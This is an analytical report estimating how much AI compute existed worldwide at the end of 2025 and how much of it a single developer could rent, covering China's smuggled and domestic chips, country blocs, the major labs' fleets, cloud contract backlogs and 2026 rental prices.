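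*The Compute Coalition* also reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI clusters in operation. Such countries may still have many chips in smaller or undisclosed sites, but there is no good estimate of how many.

### China's four sources of compute

Outside the United States, the most detailed estimate is for China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, gave almost the same total.

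| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Location of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | China |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | China |
| Rentals abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Mostly Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

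The legal purchases include almost 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e. ChinaTalk notes that each H20 may be better for inference than an H100, so the table probably understates how many copies of a model China could run. About three-quarters of the domestic compute comes from Huawei. Few independent tests of Huawei's chips exist, so they may perform worse than their ratings.

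Excluding the rentals, China has about 1.8 million H100e within its borders, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the combined speed of about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure.

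China's share varies about threefold depending on the measure.

| What is measured | China's share of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100e that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| H100e on Chinese soil | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of Chinese-owned chips | about 11% | Europe 2031 |
| H100e that Chinese companies own or rent anywhere | about 14% | ChinaTalk |
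| 16-bit speed of known clusters in China | about 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Number of chips on Chinese soil | about 18% | 何 |

The chip count and the power figure are higher than the 10% mainly because China relies on slower, less efficient chips. The 10% figure is the right one for *b* because it measures H100e by location.

#### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the compute on Chinese soil. In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk started from that figure and added 312,000 H100e for 2025. It raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

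Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total, 660,000 H100e, by combining two methods. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling raises this to about 530,000. For the last adjustment, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade (range 10% to 80%). The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then allows for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

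Much of the combined estimate's wide range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chip smuggling. The agreement among the three organisations is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the work by CNAS. ChinaTalk's figures would put about 2 million H100e in China, or 10% of the world total, if Epoch AI's estimate replaced its own.

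#### Which chips could be counted twice?

Chinese companies' rentals abroad are the main source of double counting. A large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which Oracle provides to the Chinese company ByteDance, could count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. ChinaTalk's rental estimate also covers datacentres in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia. In a total by location, all of these chips count towards the countries where they sit, but other developers can't lease them while a Chinese tenant has them.

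Smuggled chips can also appear twice, once in China and once in the country they passed through. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has proved that they went to China, but counting all of Megaspeed's imports as its datacentre capacity would be a mistake.

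Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar gap in national trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e if the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case. An estimate of Malaysia's chips based only on Malaysian records could be too high by that amount.

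An estimate of operational compute should leave chips in storage out of every country's total. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. They were part of the installed stock and on Chinese territory, but they weren't running, and mainland authorities had not approved most of the imports.

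### Three possible blocs

A bloc's membership depends on where the developer is based and on the rules of the day. For a US developer, three versions cover most of the possibilities:

- **The US alone.** This would apply if the government required the model to stay in the country, or if foreign datacentres proved impractical.
- **The allied bloc.** This adds Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Norway, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and similar allies. No formal arrangement of this kind exists. *The Compute Coalition* argues for a partnership of democracies that would speed up investment in one another's datacentres and agree on common security standards.
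- **The wide bloc.** This adds the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and other hosts. It excludes China and a few countries under heavy sanctions, whose AI compute is probably negligible.

The best estimates for the end of 2025 are as follows.

| Bloc | Share of running compute (*b*) | Range for *b* | Running compute (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 72% | 67% to 78% | 11.5 million | 8 to 14 million |
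| Allied bloc | 83% | 77% to 88% | 13.3 million | 9 to 16 million |
| Wide bloc | 90% | 86% to 93% | 14.4 million | 10 to 17 million |

The last column combines each range for *b* with the range of 12 to 18 million H100e for the world's running compute. It assumes the deployment lag is the same everywhere. Chips may take longer to come online outside the United States, given Europe's slow permits and grid connections. If so, the US share of running compute would be somewhat higher than its share of chips sold.

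The figure for the allied bloc is the least certain of the three. About 13% of the world total is outside the United States, China and Europe, and no published estimate divides it between allies such as Canada and Japan and other hosts such as Malaysia and the Gulf states. The table gives 6 percentage points to the allies and 7 to the others. Chinese companies rent compute abroad equal to about 5% of the world's installed stock, mostly in Southeast Asia, which supports giving the other hosts at least half. The allied bloc would hold 77% if the allies outside Europe had almost no AI compute, and 88% or a little more if they had nearly all of the 13%.

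Despite this uncertainty, the gain from leasing abroad is clearly modest. The allied bloc has about 15% more compute than the United States alone, and the wide bloc has about 25% more. Combining the lowest US share in the table with the highest share for the wide bloc raises the gain to about 40%. The United States as a whole had about five to seven times as much compute as OpenAI used, so most of the compute a developer could add by leasing across either bloc is in other American datacentres.

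A Chinese developer's bloc would consist of roughly 2 million H100e in China plus whatever it could rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1 million for all Chinese companies together. Those rented chips are also in the wide bloc, so the totals for Chinese and American developers overlap.

New construction may not change the balance between the blocs much. Europe 2031 lists almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, including 5 gigawatts in the Emirates alone. It forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of world capacity, measured by power, China 15%, Europe just over 5% and all other countries about 11%. On these figures, the wide bloc would still have only about a quarter more capacity than the United States.

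## How much of the compute is for hire?

The wide bloc had 14.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Owners probably kept about 6.3 million of these for their own use and rented out about 8.1 million. That makes *h*, the share of a bloc's compute that is for hire, about 56%, with a range of 45% to 65%. Customers held most of the rented compute under contracts lasting several years, so a new customer could probably have rented well under a million H100e straight away.

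OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta keep most of the chips they own for their own use. Estimating *h* therefore requires finding out who uses the chips.

### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers use for research, training and inference. When a developer belongs to a larger company, the estimate leaves out chips that the parent company rents to others or uses for unrelated products. The researchers give each input a range, sample randomly from those ranges many times, and report the median result with a 90% interval.

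| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
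| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If the five errors are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones, because OpenAI has disclosed its total electrical capacity. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips as follows.

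1. Start with the disclosed 1,900 megawatts. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 100, so the true figure could be 50 megawatts higher or lower.
2. Decide what the figure covers. The model gives a 90% chance that it means IT power. In the other 10% of cases it means whole-site power, and the model divides it by between 1.1 and 1.7.
3. Allow for mistakes in OpenAI's own number, with a factor of 0.9 to 1.2. The median is now 1,950 megawatts.
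4. Work out the mix of chips from Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025 that gives roughly 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells, plus some older A100s.
5. Convert power to speed. At 1,453 watts per Hopper and 2,090 per Blackwell, those 248 chips draw about 424 kilowatts and provide 401 H100e, or 945 per megawatt.

At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e. The full model, which includes the less efficient A100s, gives the median of 1.74 million.

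OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, OpenAI was paying about $24.4 billion a year by the end of December. A year has 8,760 hours, so at $1.70 per H100e-hour the calculation is

$24.4 billion ÷ (8,760 × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

This matches the median of Epoch AI's own spending model, which has an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods use quite different evidence, so their agreement is some reason to trust the estimate. It may be partly luck, though, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method only 384,000.

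The estimate for Anthropic relies on a guess by a competitor, OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Roughly half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo's figure may be too high. Amazon's campus in Indiana alone held about 470,000 H100e, mostly or entirely for Anthropic.

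### What Google, Meta and SpaceX keep

Google had about 3.42 million H100e running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its parent company's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud that year. But Google also uses its cloud division's chips to run its own model, Gemini, for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models take about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which divides the fleet like this:

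| Use of Google's chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Outside cloud customers | 1.1 million |
| Gemini for businesses | 0.6 million |
| DeepMind's research and consumer products | 1.0 million |
| Search, advertising and other internal uses | 0.7 million |

By this estimate, Google rents out only about a third of its running chips. The first figure could be from 0.7 to 1.4 million, because the 35% is largely guesswork. The finance chief's "half" could also refer to power, money or computing speed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. Together with that half, this would leave only 10% for consumer Gemini, search and advertising, which seems too little.

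Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running and, as far as anyone has reported, rented out none of it. Roughly half went to its recommender systems. In mid-2025 some analysts put the recommenders' share at 50% to 60%. Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its "core business", but that includes spending unrelated to AI, so less than half of its AI spending may have gone to the core business. For example, if 70% of all capital spending went to AI, 51% went to the core business, and all the non-AI spending was for the core business, then AI for the core business received only 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. The split within Meta doesn't affect *h*, since all these chips are captive either way.

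SpaceX had about 554,000 H100e at its two Memphis sites, a figure that comes largely from the company's own chip counts. It kept all of this compute for its own AI laboratory until May 2026, when it began renting some to Anthropic. Captive compute can therefore become leasable within months if its owner changes plans.

### Who uses the rest

The five developers' 6.1 million H100e leave about 9.9 million of the world's running compute. Some of this already has a known place or use:

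- about 1.6 million in China;
- about 1.6 million running recommenders and other internal systems at Google and Meta;
- about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

That leaves 5.7 million, and nobody has published a breakdown of who uses it. Epoch AI says it is likely used by smaller model developers, and for open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them) and AI for images, biology and robotics.

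Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own most of the chips in this group. Microsoft and Amazon use some for their own assistants and models, but neither discloses how many. The investment newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the leading model developers. This is weak evidence of who uses the AI chips, because Microsoft's computing business, Azure, made up only about half of Microsoft Cloud's $214 billion in revenue.

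CoreWeave's accounts are a better guide to outside demand, since its main business is renting out AI chips. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer provided 45% of its revenue and another 20%. Epoch AI concludes that these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 35% came from customers that each accounted for less than 10%.

Open-weight inference is hard to measure because many companies run these models on ordinary rented chips. CoreWeave offers a managed service that runs open-weight models and customers' own versions of them. CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that this service had signed up more than $100 million in annual revenue, about 1% of the company's total at the time. The true share of chips running open-weight models must be higher than 1%.

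Smaller developers and public supercomputers each have a modest number of chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists a 13,800-chip cluster that the French developer Mistral brought online in mid-2026, which would be about 35,000 H100e. Germany's JUPITER, one of Europe's largest public machines, has 23,536 Nvidia Hopper chips, or 0.15% of the world's running compute. Twenty such machines would account for only 3%. Some private companies outside the cloud business have more. Tesla's Cortex cluster is equivalent to about 66,000 H100s.

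These examples help to bound *h*, though they don't establish how much of the 5.7 million is captive. For the wide bloc, *h* would be 29% if owners rented out none of the 5.7 million and 68% if they rented out all of it. The lower bound is implausible because this group includes the specialist AI clouds. The upper bound would require Microsoft and Amazon to use almost none of their own chips. Assuming that 30% of the 5.7 million is captive gives the central estimate of 56%, and assuming 10% to 60% gives the range of 45% to 65%.

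### How soon a new customer could have it

Cloud companies sell some capacity on demand, by the hour and without commitment. CoreWeave (2026) reported that committed contracts brought in 98% of its revenue in the first quarters of both 2025 and 2026, which leaves about 2% for on-demand sales. On-demand rentals probably use an even smaller share of CoreWeave's chips, since short rentals usually cost more per hour. The hyperscalers have many more small customers and may sell a larger share on demand, but they don't report it. If 5% of all leasable compute were on demand, that would be about 400,000 H100e. A plausible range is 2% to 10%, or 160,000 to 800,000 H100e.

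Other customers were already using much of this capacity, so a large developer that rented it would have displaced them. The market has stayed tight since then. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of cloud capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

A developer can also reserve a fixed number of chips for some months. No large provider discloses how much it rents on these terms. CoreWeave has mostly relied on longer contracts, which make it easier to borrow money for new chips. In August 2026 it announced a large loan backed in part, for the first time, by shorter customer contracts, so this part of the market may grow.

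Most known capacity is under contract for years. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four a year earlier. In August 2026 the company described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" and the share coming up for renewal as "very limited". It had also rented out some A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, until 2029.

Rapid growth explains why so few contracts are ending. If a fleet multiplies by *g* each year and every contract lasts *T* years, then the share of today's chips whose contracts end within 12 months is

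*g*^(−(*T*−1)) − *g*^(−*T*)

If a fleet triples every year, only 0.8% of its chips come free in the next year under five-year contracts, and 7% under three-year contracts. Customers had about 7.7 million H100e of leasable compute under contract at the end of 2025. At those rates, between 60,000 and 570,000 H100e of it would come free during 2026, though the existing customers could renew.

### What the backlogs contain

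Cloud companies also report a backlog, the revenue they expect from contracts already signed. The accounting version is remaining performance obligations (RPO). The two can be nearly identical. According to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026), CoreWeave reported a backlog of $132.5 billion and RPO of $132.3 billion on 30 September 2026.

CoreWeave's schedule for its $98.8 billion of RPO in March 2026 shows how long customers have tied up its capacity.

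| Period | Share of RPO | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 36% | $17.8 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 39% | $19.3 billion |
| April 2030 to March 2033 | 25% | $8.2 billion |

CoreWeave's contracted revenue is slightly higher in the second period than in the first, because some of the datacentres were not yet running. It falls sharply only after March 2030, so a developer waiting for existing contracts to expire would wait about four years for most of the capacity.

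The hyperscalers' backlogs are larger but harder to interpret. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its commercial RPO was nearly $400 billion, with an average duration of about two years. In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for $281 billion of Microsoft's commercial RPO (Evans 2026, *Microsoft Q2 RPO Soars 110%, Led by OpenAI Commitment of $281 Billion*). By June, the total had reached $678 billion, with an average duration of 2.3 years. These totals include ordinary software subscriptions, so the short average does not mean that Microsoft's AI chips will come free in two years. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion in September 2026 (Moadel 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*).

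Much of this money is for chips that don't exist yet. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), AIStockWire adds up the signed AI compute contracts it could find and attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. But the two companies used only about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. The 89% probably overstates their share, because small customers rarely announce their contracts and the total includes some deals at their maximum value. Still, most of the gap between 89% and 18% must come from contracts for future datacentres.

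Meta's contract with CoreWeave shows how slowly a deal can turn into working chips. The companies signed it in 2025 for $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. In early 2026 Meta still accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's quarterly revenue of about $2 billion, so it was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of that average.

Developers have also signed deals with chipmakers. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of these deals for OpenAI, nearly 14 times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An estimator should not subtract such deals, or the cloud backlogs, from the compute running today, because they mostly cover machines that aren't in that total.

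Unbuilt capacity may be the easiest to get for a developer willing to wait. In November 2025 CoreWeave had about 590 megawatts running and had contracted for 2.9 gigawatts of power, of which more than 1 gigawatt was still unsold. A developer could have signed for more capacity than CoreWeave had running, but would have had to wait for the buildings and chips.

A signed contract usually binds the customer too. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Payment starts only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, and Anthropic can leave any of the three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. AIStockWire lists $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Most of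 OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much capacity it could give up if its sales disappointed.

### Models that another company hosts

A developer can reach customers without leasing chips, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' models on their own cloud services and sell access to the models. Whether this compute belongs in the developer's total depends on who pays for it.

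Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on partners' clouds and counts all the resulting sales as its own revenue. Epoch AI therefore includes these chips in Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e, of which they are probably about 10%. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of such sales. If their share was 20% to 40%, the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure near the bottom of that range, which is about a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, the chips on partners' clouds were a smaller share of its whole fleet than of its inference revenue.

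Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25%, or 440,000 H100e. Microsoft still runs OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has received no share of this revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, which can mislead anyone who estimates compute from revenue. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, but investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had raised OpenAI's number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners.

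Assigning each chip to the company that pays for it avoids double counting. Under this rule, the Azure chips are captive to Microsoft and Anthropic's hosted chips are committed to Anthropic. But all of them run the developer's model, so a forecaster counting copies of the model should include both. Hosting could give a developer with a popular model access to captive chips that their owners would not lease out, though the developer may not be able to move those chips from serving customers to research.

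### Chips that are rented but idle

A developer that rents 100,000 chips may leave some of them idle when demand is low. Epoch AI counts them all as used, because it measures the capacity available to each developer and does not model how busy the chips are. That is also the right treatment for *h*, because nobody else can rent an idle chip under contract unless the contract allows it.

Some contracts let the cloud provider resell capacity that a customer has committed to. CoreWeave reports in its accounts that it has this right for some capacity, and it reduces its expected revenue to allow for resale, but it doesn't give the amount. Customers also have a reason to keep their chips busy, because under a take-or-pay contract they owe the same whether or not they use the capacity. Filling quiet hours with research therefore costs them little.

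Even unsold chips may already have a buyer. Nvidia has agreed to pay, until April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers, under an order worth $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*.

Estimators should account for idle time when they convert chips to output, where a single utilisation rate can cover the whole fleet. If they also removed idle chips from the leasable total, they would subtract the same loss twice.

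### Captive, committed and open compute

The share for hire is probably lower in the United States than abroad, since Google, Meta and SpaceX keep most of their captive chips there. No source gives the split of captive compute between the United States and the rest of the wide bloc. If nine-tenths of it is in the United States, about 5.8 million H100e are for hire there, which makes *h* about 51% for the US, and another 2.3 million are for hire in the rest of the bloc. Leasing abroad would then add about 40% to what a US developer could rent at home, whereas the rest of the bloc adds only 25% to total running compute. But if the chips that Chinese companies already rent abroad are excluded, the gain from leasing abroad is only roughly 20%.

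The table divides the wide bloc's 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. "Measured" figures come mainly from a company's own disclosures of chips or power, "inferred" figures depend on an estimated split or a third party's figures, and "unknown" figures are assumptions with little direct evidence.

| Status | User | H100e | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | Google's own models and products | 2.3 million | 16% | Inferred |
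| Captive | Meta | 1.7 million | 12% | Inferred |
| Captive | SpaceX | 0.6 million | 4% | Measured |
| Captive | Other owners | 1.7 million | 12% | Unknown |
| Committed | OpenAI | 1.7 million | 12% | Measured |
| Committed | Anthropic | 1.2 million | 8% | Inferred |
| Committed | Chinese companies renting abroad | 1.0 million | 7% | Inferred |
| Committed | All other customers | 3.8 million | 26% | Unknown |
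| Open | On-demand customers | 0.4 million | 3% | Unknown, except at CoreWeave |

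## Could one developer outbid everyone else for the chips?

One developer probably couldn't outbid everyone else for most of the chips. Within a year, a developer with a clearly better model could perhaps get 30% of the compute for hire, with a range of 15% to 50%. This share is *d* in the formula for obtainable compute. Several leading developers bidding at once could together get much more.

### What each side assumes

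In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor thought competition for chips would keep a developer from renting many more than it already had. A reader replied in the comments that competition would have the opposite effect, because a company with the only AI able to replace skilled workers would earn the most from each hour of chip time and so would outbid every other customer. It could then keep spending its earnings on more chips until its model was running in most of the world's datacentres.

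Suppose one H100 runs one copy of the model and customers pay $20 for an hour of that copy's work. The developer could then pay almost $20 an hour for the chip. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, so the developer could outbid other renters who valued the chip at $2, or even $10, an hour.

The argument assumes that no rival has a similar model and that owners will rent to the highest bidder. It also assumes that pay for the work stays the same no matter how many copies of the model are doing it, which is doubtful. The first million copies would take the best-paid tasks. If the ten-millionth copy could earn only $3 an hour, the developer would stop bidding at $3.

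The same reader also considered two developers with equally good models. They would bid against each other and far outbid all other customers, so the cloud companies' chips would run advanced AI whichever developer won.

A second reader objected to the timing, arguing that a developer earns nothing from extra chips until customers decide to buy the work, and that cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to others. The reader therefore expected ordinary customers to keep most of the compute in the first round of buying, though even a small fraction of it could greatly increase the number of copies. One of the post's authors agreed that contracts would tie up some capacity and said it wasn't obvious how fast a developer's access would grow. The first reader accepted that there would be a delay but doubted that much would change during it. By the end, they mainly disagreed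 about how long the delay would last.

### One developer or all of them

Suppose 8 million H100e are for hire and two developers with equally good models lease 4 million each. Together they would run copies of their models on all 8 million, so a forecast of the total can leave out *d*.

The claim about all developers together is easier to defend because it requires only that advanced AI earn more per chip than other uses do, not that any company have a lasting lead or enormous funds. Rivalry between developers, which was Stewart Hunter and Taylor's reason for a low count, doesn't affect the developers' combined total.

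At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic held about 2.9 million of the 8.1 million H100e for hire in the wide bloc, or 36%, so advanced AI had not taken over the rental market. Other customers may have kept some of the rest because they had signed contracts earlier, but many of them were presumably also earning enough from their chips to keep paying for them.

### Renting a rival's datacentre

In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a datacentre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models. This is the clearest evidence that competitors will lease to each other. Anthropic said the deal would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, Axios reported. Epoch AI estimates the site's compute at 276,000 H100e, which equals 23% of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

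SpaceX disclosed the terms when it filed to sell shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) through May 2029. The fee is lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity comes online. Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

The price per chip is uncertain because the deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus 2. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the rent would be

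$15 billion ÷ (276,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $6.20 per H100e-hour

The true figure must be lower, but it could still be well above the $1.70 used to check OpenAI's spending at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, which is less than a year's rent.

Anthropic needed the chips urgently. It had been limiting how much customers could use its Claude models, and on the day it announced the lease it doubled one of the main limits on its coding tool, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. As the outbidding argument predicts, a developer with more demand than its chips could serve paid a competitor a high price for capacity.

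SpaceX had less use for Colossus 1 than the argument requires, though. It had moved its training to Colossus 2 and told investors that the lease was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to link the site to its other datacentres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. The lease shows that a rival will rent out chips it doesn't need, but it is weaker evidence that a rival would give up chips it was using for its best model.

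By November, the arrangement had grown to two agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, was paying SpaceX another $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029 (IT之家, *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). The two companies, both competitors of SpaceX, would together pay it about $48 billion a year.

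Anthropic may not keep leasing compute from SpaceX, so a forecast for 2028 shouldn't treat that compute as secure. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the leases would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more. Either side can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so either could end both by the end of May.

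### Rents through the autumn

Rental prices rose for most of 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that they had risen about 30% since the start of the year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Rental prices rose much faster in the autumn. Ornn, which publishes an index of prices from completed rental deals, recorded peaks in October and November for three of Nvidia's main chips. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the late-November prices and how far each had fallen from its peak, so the peaks can be calculated.

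| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Date of peak | Late-November rent | Fall | Late-November rent per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about $14.30 | mid-October | $10.87 | 24% | $4.30 |
| B200 | about $9.95 | 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% | $3.58 |
| H200 | about $7.77 | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% | $6.53 |

*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that even after its fall, the B200's rent was 48% higher than in late August. That puts the August price at about $6.13, so the rent must have risen by roughly 60% in ten or eleven weeks before it fell.

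These are prices for short rentals, so they respond to shortages much faster than the average price large customers pay under long contracts. A 60% increase in the index therefore doesn't mean that developers' bills rose 60%.

The last column again shows how much renters value memory, which an H100e rating leaves out. An H200 costs nearly twice as much to rent as a B200 for the same rated speed, but both cost roughly 5 cents an hour per gigabyte of memory.

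### The surplus in late November

In the last week of November, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that prices were starting to cool more broadly. Its first example was SpaceX, which had cut what it charged for small clusters of Blackwells from $15 or more per chip-hour to $10–12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so small customers no longer had to pay extra to get chips.

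SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price at the time. A seller that expected rents to keep rising would have little reason to offer that discount months in advance.

Longer contracts became cheaper too. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks. The head of Featherless AI, a small AI company, said it had signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average. Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said rents for large training clusters were still going up. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX leases out chips, but rents for large clusters could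 be rising while others fall. A developer training a large model needs tens of thousands of chips linked at one site, and a collection of small clusters can't replace them.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". One suggested cause is a new US export rule that stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, which means many owners may need new customers. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building datacentres also reduced demand for servers.

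Because of those construction delays, a developer may not be able to rent the compute in an unsold server, since there may be no powered building to put it in. There could be too many servers and too few finished datacentres at the same time, and chip prices would then fall while rents for working clusters stayed high. The fall in Ornn's index suggests that some of the surplus was in working chips, but it doesn't show how much.

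Some of the resold capacity came from AI developers. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were looking for other tenants. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, repeats one broker's example of a well-known start-up that was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected developers to rent out their chips between training runs.

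Contracts would slow a dominant developer down less where customers have the right to resell, because a high enough bidder can take over their chips years before the contracts expire. But the early evidence of such resale consists of a few brokers' accounts, and nobody has estimated how much capacity has changed hands this way.

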